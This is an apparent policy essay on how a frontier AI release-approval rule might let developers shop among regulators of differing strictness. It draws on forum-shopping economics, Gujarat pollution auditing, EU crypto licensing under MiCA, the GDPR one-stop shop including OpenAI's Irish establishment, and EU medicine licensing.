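Replacing the developer's choice of regulator with a lottery blocks seven or eight more safe models for each extra unsafe one it stops. Going from the lottery to three approvals blocks about 17 more safe models for each extra unsafe one. That would be well worth it if the unsafe model could help someone start an epidemic, but clearly not if the worst it could do was give bad tax advice. A government that wants to require three approvals should therefore probably do so only for the few dangers serious enough to justify blocking that many safe models.

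### Safe developers prefer the lenient regulator too

A company with a safe model has a 95 percent chance of approval from the lenient regulator and an 80 percent chance from the strict one. If a refusal closes every market, the company has good reason to choose the lenient regulator, however confident it is in its model. Applying there therefore reveals little about whether the company has something to hide. The strict regulator reviews few models or none, so its examiners get less practice at a job that changes every few months, and the best of them may leave for the lenient regulator.

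*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives the standard explanation for why anyone would choose a tough examiner. In the model, the owner of a product, such as a proposed technical standard, picks a certifier to convince users of the product's worth. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give the owner's interests relative to the users'. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users, or persuades them to pay more.

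Suppose everyone knows that, before counting its hidden quality, a product is worth 2 points less to users than what they have now. The hidden quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to +10, and only the certifier can see it. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse the product if its hidden quality was at least +2, which happens 40 percent of the time. But users will accept an endorsement as long as endorsed products are, on average, no worse than what they have. A more lenient certifier could therefore endorse everything above −6, because the average hidden quality of what it endorses would still be +2. The owner picks this certifier and gets the endorsement 80 percent of the time. Users would ignore an endorsement from an even more lenient one.

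A less attractive product needs a tougher certifier. If users knew it was 4 points worse than what they have, they would trust only a certifier that refused everything below −2. Owners of weak products can also offer users concessions, such as free licences. Lerner and Tirole find that strong products go to friendlier certifiers and come with fewer concessions.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) tested this in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, using a database of nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. The bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them. They also tended to work in more mature fields, and the economists used maturity as a rough proxy for attractive technology. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where few bodies competed. Since there are only a handful of AI regulators, the theory may not predict the details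 well.

Still, in Lerner and Tirole's account, users' scepticism limits how lenient a useful certifier can be. A first-decision rule would remove that limit, because the strict country would have to open its market to whatever the lenient regulator approves, even if nobody there respects that regulator's judgment. Customers could refuse to buy, but most of them care whether a model works for them, and many of the gravest risks of frontier models fall on other people.

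Some evidence from banking suggests that strict regulators don't always lose business. In *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, Morrison and White (2009) find that when countries regulate separately and capital can move, the better-regulated economy benefits, while banks in the weaker one end up smaller and less efficient. Common rules protect the weaker economy, but they generally hold everyone to the weakest regulator's standard. In earlier work, Morrison and White assumed that a bank approved by a tough regulator can raise more deposits. An AI developer that sells to hospitals might similarly value a tough regulator's approval.

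But a first-decision rule makes the strict regulator's approval riskier to seek. If retries are allowed, the developer of a safe model can apply to the strict regulator first and, if refused, lose only some time before trying the lenient one. If the first decision binds, a developer that chooses the strict regulator has an 80 percent chance of approval instead of 95 percent. The strict regulator's approval would have to be worth about 19 percent more than the lenient one's to make up for that.

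*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) reaches a similar result for certifiers. Sellers often begin with a demanding certifier and move down after a rejection, as researchers do with journals. They are more willing to try the demanding certifier first if they are patient and buyers are unlikely to hear about a rejection. When a regulator forces certifiers to disclose failed applications, some sellers go straight to an easier certifier. A refusal that closed every market would hurt a developer much more than bad publicity, so it should push developers harder toward lenient regulators.

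### Withdrawing before the refusal

The figures for a binding first decision leave out developers that withdraw before a refusal. If only completed decisions count and a developer always foresees a refusal, the rule has no effect, and the chance that an unsafe model is released returns to 56.8 percent with independent errors. If the developer foresees half of all refusals, the chance is 47.2 percent. The lenient regulator approves 40 percent of unsafe models, and half of the remaining 60 percent are withdrawn and sent to the moderate regulator. It approves a fifth of those, adding 6 percentage points, and the strict regulator adds another 1.2 in the same way. When regulators differ only in strictness, withdrawing doesn't help the developer because the next regulator would also refuse the model.

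Farhi and colleagues describe several ways credit rating agencies let clients avoid a bad rating. A company that appealed a proposed rating and lost could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the agency might then never publish the rating. Agencies also sold advance assessments of how a planned deal would affect a client's rating. A client who disliked the assessment could decide not to request a rating. In June 2008 the American securities regulator proposed that agencies publish all their ratings.

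Regulators would have their own reasons to allow this. Early conversations help a developer fix faults, and a quiet withdrawal avoids a dispute. Regulators may also fear losing applicants. In Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's theory, demanding certifiers would not agree to disclose failed applications, because that would make all of them less attractive. Even a demanding certifier with no rivals of its own kind would keep rejections secret. An agreement between countries would therefore probably have to require regulators to disclose them.

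One remedy is to tie the developer to a regulator from the day it files, as Dublin III did when it sent people who had withdrawn an asylum claim back to the country where they first applied. This would catch most late withdrawals, but not a developer that learns the likely answer in informal talks before filing. The rule could count those talks as well, but then companies might stop asking for advice.

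### Regulators that want the business

So far the three error rates have stayed fixed, but regulators can change them. Suppose the moderate regulator's government wants AI companies to open offices in its country. If developers choose by leniency alone, raising the regulator's error rate from 20 to 30 percent wins it no applications, because the lenient regulator is still at 40. It has to exceed 40 percent to win any, and the lenient regulator can respond by raising its own rate further. Letting developers choose then leads to more errors than the table shows. With a lottery, lowering its standards doesn't change how many cases a regulator gets.

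*Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, a Bank of England staff paper by Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis, examines such a contest between financial regulators that want both stability and growth. It finds that a race to deregulate becomes more likely when the more cautious regulator starts to care more about growth, but does not start when the more growth-minded one does. For AI, this suggests paying more attention to a strict country whose ministers have begun to talk about investment than to one that has always been permissive. The paper also finds that other government inducements to keep banks, such as tax breaks, affect how strict financial regulators around the world choose to be.

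Competition need not lower standards. A regulator could attract safe developers by rejecting fewer safe models by mistake, or by hiring more staff to decide faster. If it approved 98 percent of safe models and only 10 percent of unsafe ones, careful companies would prefer it to the lenient regulator. But lowering the pass mark is a much quicker way to attract developers than building that skill, which takes years and money.

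### Taking the choice away in Gujarat

The lottery in the example has a real counterpart in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

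The researchers randomly put 233 of the experiment's 473 plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, plants no longer picked their auditors, who were randomly assigned instead. A central fund paid the auditors a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers visited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the readings, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

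Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers' readings put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' figures sat just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants covered by the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

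Every plant that got random assignment also got central payment and back-checks, so the trial measured only their combined effect. Comparing the two years cannot isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus either, because auditors and plants were also getting used to the system.

Random assignment alone may not have made the auditors more accurate. It removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, and central payment stops the plant from withholding the fee. But an auditor with a guaranteed client and a flat fee could still save money by staying at home and inventing the readings. Back-checks make that risky. In the three-regulator example, the lottery works by sending fewer models to the lenient regulator, whose error rate stays at 40 percent. In Gujarat, the auditors themselves improved, and getting AI regulators to do the same would probably require someone to repeat a sample of their tests.

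## Crypto licences: one national approval opens the whole EU market

Unlike the plants in Gujarat, which lost the power to choose their examiner, crypto firms in the EU can still choose theirs, and a good choice is worth a great deal to them. Since 30 December 2024, a company that runs a crypto exchange or holds customers' coins has needed a licence under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Any of the 27 member states can issue the licence, and the company can then serve customers in all of them, which the industry calls passporting.

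Under MiCA, countries must accept each other's approvals but not each other's refusals, roughly the reverse of EU asylum law. MiCA therefore shows how companies behave when they need only one country's approval.

### How the passport works

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023) requires a firm to apply in the country where it has its registered office. The firm must do at least part of its business there, run its affairs from within the EU and have at least one director who lives in the EU. A company from Singapore or California can meet these conditions by setting up a subsidiary, so it can choose where to apply if it will pay for an office and some staff. Once the application is complete, the regulator has 40 working days to decide.

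To expand, the firm sends its home regulator a list of the countries it wants to serve, the services it will offer and a starting date. The home regulator passes this on to the regulators in those countries, but the firm does not need their approval. It can start within 15 days of sending the list and needs no office in the other countries.

Regulators in other EU countries can act later, but only in stages. A regulator with "clear and demonstrable grounds" for suspecting irregularities must first tell the home regulator and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators. If the irregularities continue and break the rules, the regulator can take its own measures, including barring the firm from its territory. This right to object concerns the firm's conduct, so a regulator in Paris that thinks its counterpart in Malta reviews applications too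 quickly would still have to find something wrong with the firm.

MiCA does not stop a firm refused in one country from applying in another. Regulators must report refusals to ESMA, but a refusal does not bind other regulators. In the three-regulator example, this arrangement let through the most unsafe products.

Crypto firms already operating legally under national rules could continue without a MiCA licence for up to 18 months, until 1 July 2026 or an earlier date set by their country. They lost that right as soon as a regulator refused them a licence, so an established exchange risked its existing business by applying to a regulator that might refuse.

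### Malta's early licences

The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) issued its first MiCA licences on 27 January 2025, four weeks after the rules took effect. One went to OKX, a large international exchange. By mid-2025 Malta had issued five, behind only Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11, according to CoinGeek, a crypto news site. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta. In June, Reuters quoted a senior regulatory official who wondered how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so quickly and still check them properly.

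The licence counts are weak evidence. The Netherlands gave existing firms only six months to get a licence, while other countries allowed up to 18, so firms there had to apply early. The Dutch regulator also issued its first licences on the day the rules took effect, so Malta was not alone in being fast. The number of licences matters less than who holds them. The ten largest platforms handle about 90 percent of crypto trading, so a country could oversee much of the European market after issuing just three licences.

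In April 2025 ESMA decided to review how Malta's MFSA had handled one licence. It published a summary that July, and the report did not name the firm, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report*. The MFSA fully met expectations on staffing and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on the authorisation itself, BusinessNow.mt reports. Several "material issues" were still unresolved when the MFSA approved the firm.

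According to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*, the reviewers found that Malta had enough staff with good expertise, contrary to what the official quoted by Reuters had suspected. But they wrote that the process "should have been more thorough" and should have taken long enough for a proper assessment. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that they also found it unclear why the MFSA had not used the authorisation process to get key deficiencies fixed first.

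That last criticism seems to me the most serious one for anybody designing a release rule.

An applicant will fix almost anything to get a licence, but once it has one, the regulator has to argue with it or fine it to get changes. A crypto regulator can still withdraw a licence later, but if an AI developer publishes the files needed to run a model, no regulator can recall the copies.

The review does not show that Malta approved a bad firm. With another two months, the firm might have fixed everything and received the same licence. The approval would then have been premature but not wrongful. The reviewers also examined only one file, from a regulator whose speed had already caused concern, and had no German or Dutch file to compare it with.

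### Efficient or lenient?

Malta replied that it had a head start. It has regulated crypto firms since 2018 under a national law similar to MiCA, and the MFSA (2025) said it had used seven years' experience to make its licensing efficient. The regulator welcomed the review and said it was adopting the recommendations. It quoted the overall finding that it was "largely meeting expectations" but did not mention the lower grade for authorisation.

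The head start probably explains at least some of the speed. A regulator that has supervised an exchange for years already knows its managers and systems. MiCA also allowed countries to use a simplified procedure for firms that already had a national licence, as long as the regulator checked that they met the new requirements before approving them. The reviewers complained that Malta left some of those checks until after approval.

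Firms also had ordinary reasons to choose Malta. English is an official language there, so international companies have less to translate. Some firms already had offices, staff and lawyers on the island and had little reason to move to Frankfurt, where the examiner was stricter. Even firms that wanted a quick decision did not necessarily want a careless review.

The MFSA also pointed to its enforcement record of over 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties. The penalties average about €6,900 per action, which would not worry a global exchange. The MFSA says it puts more weight on making firms fix their problems. That can work better than fines, but these totals don't show whether it did here.

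Having several regulators assess the same applications would provide better evidence. ESMA could draw a random sample of files from Malta, Germany and the Netherlands, remove the names and the original decisions, and give each file to examiners from two other countries. If Malta were merely efficient, the examiners would approve Maltese firms about as often as German and Dutch ones, whereas if it were lenient, they would find more unresolved problems in the Maltese files. This is close to the back-checking in Gujarat, and it would cost little compared with the failure of an exchange.

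The time spent on each application would also help show how thorough a regulator is. An experienced regulator should handle simple cases quickly but take longer over a complicated group with companies in six countries. One that approves both in the same few weeks is probably not checking carefully.

Researchers could also trace what happened to firms that failed to get a licence in another country. ESMA already receives notice of refusals, but it would also need notice of withdrawn applications. If many firms that had withdrawn applications in Germany later obtained Maltese licences, that would be strong evidence of forum shopping. It would not quite prove that the Maltese regulator was more lenient, because a firm might have fixed its application in between.

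Customer losses matter most in the end, but they are a slow and noisy measure. A country with five licensed firms could have a terrible record because of one hack, or a perfect one through luck.

### France threatens to refuse passports

In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) asked for ESMA to take over supervision of the largest crypto firms. In their paper, *European crypto-asset markets’ framework*, they called it "legitimate in itself" for a platform to serve Europe from one country, but warned that this could lead regulators to compete with each other. They said that efforts to align national practice had quickly reached their limits. ESMA receives reports on the largest firms under MiCA, but it cannot license or sanction them.

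The head of the French regulator, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, went further and raised the possibility of blocking firms licensed elsewhere. She worried that companies were looking for countries with looser standards, according to CryptoSlate's *France moves to block crypto firms despite MiCA licenses*. Under MiCA's staged procedure, France would have had trouble blocking a firm just because it distrusted the regulator that approved it. The threat was probably more useful as pressure to change the law. But if many countries carried it out, firms would again need approval market by market, and the passport would be much less useful.

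French, Austrian and Italian officials have their own interests in central supervision, which would move oversight of large firms from smaller rivals such as Malta to ESMA, in Paris. But their argument doesn't depend on Malta being careless. If ten platforms dominate the market and each can choose among 27 regulators, even good regulators will feel some pressure to be accommodating.

The three regulators also described a problem that more careful licensing would not solve. Some groups set up a licensed broker in the EU that passes customers' orders to a trading platform outside the EU. The European regulator can inspect the broker, but the important decisions happen abroad, and the regulator may not get data on the trades. The three regulators wanted brokers to use only platforms regulated under MiCA or equivalent rules. An AI regulator could have similar trouble if it dealt with a local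 subsidiary while the developer's engineers, test results and computers were in another country.

### One supervisor, perhaps

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the authorisation and supervision of all crypto providers to ESMA, as part of a larger package on financial markets. Providers would then no longer be able to choose their regulator. Maldonado (2026) reports in *El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA* that the European Central Bank backed the idea in its financial stability review of 18 November 2026, including giving ESMA the power to impose sanctions.

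National governments want something narrower. The position that finance ministers agreed on 9 October 2026 would put an estimated ten to fifteen crypto firms under ESMA's supervision, and national regulators could still pause most of the decisions transferred to ESMA's executive board, according to Mulder (2026), a public affairs consultant writing in *EU Friday*. Austria's finance minister accepted the compromise even though it did not address all of the country's concerns, according to APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026).

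The European Parliament's economic committee adopted its own version on 7 December by 38 votes to 8. *ECON votes to adopt MISP*, in Asset Servicing Times, reports that this version too would put only the significant crypto firms under ESMA, after a transition run by national authorities. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text, so for now national regulators license all crypto firms.

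If ESMA supervised only the significant firms, it would cover most of the trading, but a new exchange could still get its first licence from a lenient national regulator, grow across the EU and come under ESMA only once it had millions of customers. ESMA would then have to decide whether to reopen an approval that many people already relied on. This problem would matter less for frontier AI, because few companies can build the largest models and most of them are well known before they apply.

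A single supervisor also has drawbacks. Its mistakes apply across the EU, and a good firm that it wrongly refuses has no other regulator to try. Malta's experience would also be less useful unless ESMA hired the people who have it. Whether the change reduces wrongful approvals depends on how well ESMA supervises. If it were as lenient as the most lenient national regulator, customers would gain only consistency.

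### If a refusal had closed the EU

Making refusals binding as well would have turned MiCA into a first-decision rule.

That would have stopped firms that failed in one country and then applied in another, but not a firm that applied first in Malta and got its licence there.

Malta would also have looked more attractive, even to well-run firms, because a refusal in Paris could have shut them out of the whole EU market. The transition rules already gave established firms a weaker form of this incentive.

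France would have gained the power to shut a firm out of Malta, but only if the firm applied in France first, which it would have had good reason not to do. In return, France would have had to accept Malta's approvals, with no right to bar a firm later unless the rule kept MiCA's exception for firms that keep breaking the law.

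## Data protection: one lead authority, chosen by where a company sets up

EU data protection law lets regulators in other EU countries intervene before a decision becomes final, whereas under MiCA they have no say before a crypto firm gets its licence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives a company operating across borders a single lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. Other regulators can object to its proposed decisions, and a board on which they all sit settles disputes. This system, known as the one-stop shop, covers the 27 EU countries plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

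Under the GDPR, companies launch products without prior approval, and regulators investigate afterwards, often because someone has complained. But a regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, which can force a chatbot off the market. Once the authorities agree on a decision, it binds all of them, whether it punishes the company or clears it. The one-stop shop is therefore fairly close to a first-decision rule with a right to object.

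### From draft to binding decision

Under Article 56, the authority where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead. Another authority can handle a case that affects only its own residents, but it must first tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself.

Article 60 sets out the normal procedure. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.

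If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national authorities. Under Article 65, the Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the matter is complex. If it cannot reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

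In an emergency, Article 66 lets any authority concerned impose temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent decision to make them last. In July 2023 Norway's authority banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising without their consent. In October, at its request, the Board told the Irish authority, Meta's lead, to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. Hamburg's regulator tried to stop Facebook from using WhatsApp data in 2021, but the Board saw no urgency and the three-month order lapsed.

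### ChatGPT gets a lead authority

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority, and any national regulator could act against it. Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy.

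Within weeks, the ban led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Meanwhile, regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations.

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the provider of ChatGPT in the European Economic Area, as OpenAI had told users it would. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment the same day and became the lead authority. Three weeks earlier, Italy's Garante had formally charged OpenAI with breaking the GDPR. The Garante sent the Irish commission the parts of the case about continuing conduct but kept those about conduct it considered finished. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million.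 It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using people's data and had failed to report the March 2023 fault to it. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign across Italian media.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court hearing OpenAI's appeal, annulled the whole decision. It held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have passed all of it to Ireland once Ireland became the lead authority. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

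The court relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which allows the lead role to move until an authority reaches a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion concerned continuing infringements, whereas OpenAI's had ended before February 2024. The judge noted that the Board had said only that the question "mainly" arises with continuing infringements. Under the Garante's reading, a court would also have to examine what a company had done, and for how long, before deciding which authority was entitled to investigate. Other national authorities had already handed their files to Ireland.

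The annulment is the latest known outcome. The Garante said in March 2026 that it needed to see the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, and the court published them in May. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The Italian fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

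OpenAI changed regulators after one of them had charged it, whereas under Dublin III an asylum seeker could not normally change the responsible country just by moving. The Board let cases move until a final decision because an authority can enforce a decision more easily against a company with an office in its own country, and because the date of a final decision is easy to establish. The Board also limited the damage, since the new lead authority can use the evidence the old one gathered, and the old one can usually still object to the draft. The case still strengthens the argument for tying an AI developer to its regulator from the day it files, because a developer that disliked the examiner's questions could otherwise change regulators by opening an office elsewhere.

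### Why Dublin?

OpenAI registered its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault and six days before the Italian ban. The ban therefore cannot have prompted the registration, and OpenAI may well have begun preparing for it before the fault. OpenAI also told users about the February 2024 change before the Garante charged the company, though by then the Italian investigation had been running for months.

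OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave several reasons for choosing Ireland. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI to set up Dublin office before year-end* (2023), he cited the country's workforce and policies, and said talks with privacy regulators would happen wherever the company opened an office. He told Reuters that Ireland was a good place to engage with Europe on regulation and business development, and that tax had played no role because OpenAI made no profit (Tong, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI to open Dublin office*). OpenAI gave regulation as one of its reasons, but did not say that it expected gentler treatment.

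Outside observers drew that conclusion. Fortune (2023) noted that Ireland's authority was generally quite friendly to large technology companies. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the move as an effort to reduce friction with regulators across the EU. These are reasonable guesses, but the known facts also fit a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI could have reduced investigations in several countries to one by setting up in almost any EU country, and Ireland was an obvious place to find English-speaking staff who knew the industry because Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok were already there. The Rome court made no finding about motive.

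Whether the Irish subsidiary should have counted as OpenAI's main establishment is a separate question. In February 2024, two days before OpenAI's switch took effect, the Board adopted an opinion that a head office is a main establishment only if it is in the EU, decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to get those decisions carried out (RPC, *EDPB adopts opinion on "main establishment" of a controller in the EU*, 2024). Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher whose complaint had led to the Polish investigation, told ITPro that OpenAI's American headquarters made the substantial decisions about design. The Rome court called the Irish company OpenAI's "single establishment" and relied on the Irish authority's recognition of it, without examining who in the company decided what.

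A strict test of this kind would make it hard to switch regulators, because a developer would have to move the people who run its products, and few American AI companies would do that just to change regulators. But a developer that failed the test would have no lead authority and would again have to deal with some 30 countries at once. A first-decision rule based on a company's real home would have the same problem with most frontier developers, which are based in California or China. If those places stayed outside the agreement, the rule would need another way to choose which regulator decides first.

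### What objections achieved

The Board's decisions on Irish cases show that a right to object can make a large difference, at least to the fines. The Irish authority began investigating how WhatsApp explained its use of personal data in December 2018 and circulated a draft decision two years later, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Several authorities objected. The Board found further infringements and told Ireland to reconsider the fine, taking the whole Facebook group's turnover into account. It also cut WhatsApp's deadline to comply from six months to three. In September 2021 Ireland announced a fine of €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

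In the Meta transfer case, the Irish authority found that Facebook was unlawfully sending Europeans' data to the United States and proposed ordering it to stop. It did not propose a fine, arguing that one would go beyond what was proportionate and necessary. Only four of the 47 authorities concerned (Germany has several) objected to the lack of a fine. The Board agreed with them and told Ireland to start its calculation at between 20 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. In May 2023, Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR so far.

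A third case is closer to a wrongful approval. In its draft, Ireland accepted that Facebook could justify personalised advertising as part of its contract with users, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for explaining this badly. The Board rejected the legal argument, and Facebook was fined €210 million in January 2023. Without the objections, the draft would have settled the legal question in Facebook's favour for every authority involved.

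| Case | Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta transfers, 2023 | none | €1.2 billion |

Other regulators' objections added about €1.55 billion to the fines in these three cases, even measured from the top of each draft range. By July 2024 Ireland had imposed about €2.8 billion in GDPR fines, the highest total of any country, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. These increases made up more than half of that total.

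Later Irish decisions went more smoothly. No authority objected to the drafts that led to a €310 million fine on LinkedIn in 2024 and a €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025. The Irish authority may have learned what its peers would accept and raised its proposals to match. But it had also changed leadership in early 2024, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the Board.

If objections worked this well on AI approvals, they could prevent more mistakes than assigning regulators by lottery. In the three-regulator example, the lenient regulator wrongly approves 40 percent of unsafe models. If the other two spotted half of those mistakes and a board upheld every objection, the share wrongly approved would fall to 20 percent, slightly below the 23.3 percent under a lottery, and developers could still choose where to file. But the other regulators would need the staff and access to check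 the lenient one's work, and finding a dangerous ability that its tests missed is much harder than disputing the size of a fine from a written draft.

### The argument over Irish enforcement

Regulators can object only once there is a draft. This matters a great deal in Ireland's case because critics have long accused the Irish authority of taking years to produce one, or of avoiding some questions altogether. In the Facebook advertising dispute, the Board told the Irish authority to investigate how the company handled sensitive data, an issue the original complaint had raised in May 2018. The authority refused and went to court, arguing that the Board could not direct a national authority's investigations. It lost in January 2025, nearly seven years after the complaint. The EU's General Court also rejected its argument that reopening the files would cause delay, PPC Land reports.

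Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has brought many of the complaints, says Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it has imposed on large technology companies. This is weak evidence of leniency, because under Irish law the authority cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies facing huge fines nearly always appeal. The group's concern about independence is stronger. In September 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta and had run public policy at Facebook Ireland, as one of the three commissioners. Sweeney may prove a strict regulator, but a country that hosts most of an industry will tend to find its experts in that industry.

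The Irish authority's defence is that careful decisions last longer. Helen Dixon, its head until 2024, supported regulating generative AI but warned in 2023 against hurried bans that "really aren't going to stand up", ITPro reported. The Italian fine failed because of a dispute over who could decide, not because the Garante had been careless with the evidence. The original Italian ban, which Dixon's remark seems aimed at, led OpenAI to make changes faster than any other measure did.

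The authority has also acted firmly on AI without imposing fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop for good. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. These cases show that the authority sometimes restrains the companies it hosts, but they don't explain why nobody has reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

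An EU regulation on GDPR procedure, adopted in November 2025, deals mainly with delay. From April 2027, lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases, while simpler cases will have a 12-month limit. Lead authorities must also send their counterparts an early summary of the main issues, so that disagreements about what to investigate come up before the work is finished. Common rules will cover which complaints authorities must accept and when the parties can comment. The regulation does not change how a company's lead authority is determined.

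### Other laws, other regulators

An authority that cannot act under the GDPR may be able to use another law. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million, more than 50 times the fine that OpenAI escaped, over Facebook's access to photos on Android phones. It also gave Meta 60 days to ask users for consent again and leave the setting off by default, according to Wraight (2026), in *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos*. Ireland is Meta's lead authority under the GDPR, but the Garante used the rules that implement the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that covers access to information on people's devices and has no one-stop shop. Panetta, in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, concludes that these rules are enforceable in their own right.

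A country bound by another country's AI approval could do something similar under its consumer, copyright or child protection law. That would help if the first regulator had missed a real danger. But if countries did it often, the first decision would no longer bind them in practice, and developers would again need each government's consent.

Companies without an EU establishment remain exposed to regulators in every member state. The Garante's ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was still in place in March 2026. In July the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, partly for naming an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. A representative gives regulators someone to contact, but only an establishment gives the company a lead authority.

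### How dear is the choice?

OpenAI's Dublin office opened with three advertised jobs, one of them in payroll. Setting up a real European business costs much more, but a company that wants to sell in Europe would pay most of that anyway. Choosing Dublin over Rome may add almost nothing to the cost, or even reduce it, given Ireland's lower taxes and English-speaking staff. Assigning the lead authority by where a company sets up therefore let OpenAI choose its regulator at a cost that a frontier developer would hardly notice.

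The tie does limit shopping in another way. A company chooses one home for all its products, and moving later means shifting staff, contracts and perhaps its tax affairs. It cannot easily send a safe chatbot to a strict authority and a doubtful one to a lenient authority. This would help with AI releases, because a developer could not pick a regulator to suit a particular model's weaknesses. The developer would still choose a home with future models in mind, though, and the host country would have a lasting interest in keeping the developer happy.

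Ireland's reputation for slowness would put developers off under a release rule. Under the GDPR, a company usually keeps operating while the regulator investigates, so a five-year investigation is convenient. A developer waiting for permission to release a model would lose money every week, and competitors would overtake the model before a slow regulator decided. Developers would instead look for a regulator that approves releases quickly, which might not be Ireland's.

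## Medicines: the company picks the first country, and the others may object

Medicine makers cannot sell a product in the EU until a regulator approves it, and AI developers would face a similar requirement under a release rule. For most medicines, the company chooses which country examines the product first. The other countries must then accept that country's judgment unless they see a serious danger to public health.

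This system mostly handles generics, which are copies of older medicines. National authorities license about 90 percent of the medicines entering the EU market, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), and most of those are generics. The newest and riskiest classes of medicine go through a central procedure, where the company cannot choose the country.

### Two routes from one country to the others

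*Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) provides two routes to licensing a medicine in several EU countries. A company whose medicine already has a licence in one country uses mutual recognition to extend it to others. If the medicine has no licence yet, the company can apply in several countries at once through the decentralised procedure, which the EU added in 2004. On both routes, the company asks one country, called the reference member state, to write the assessment, and lists the other countries where it wants to sell.

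In the decentralised procedure, the reference state has 120 days to draft its assessment and the listed countries have 90 days to respond. In mutual recognition, each side has 90 days. The clock stops while the company answers questions. If everyone agrees, each country issues its own licence, which should take another 30 days but often takes longer.

Companies cannot avoid these routes by filing separate national applications. Once a company has applied or won approval in one member state, it must use mutual recognition to enter another, according to *Unrealized potential of drug repositioning in Europe during COVID-19 and beyond*. This limited single-application rule stops parallel applications, but a company that fails with one reference state can start again with another. It must disclose any earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

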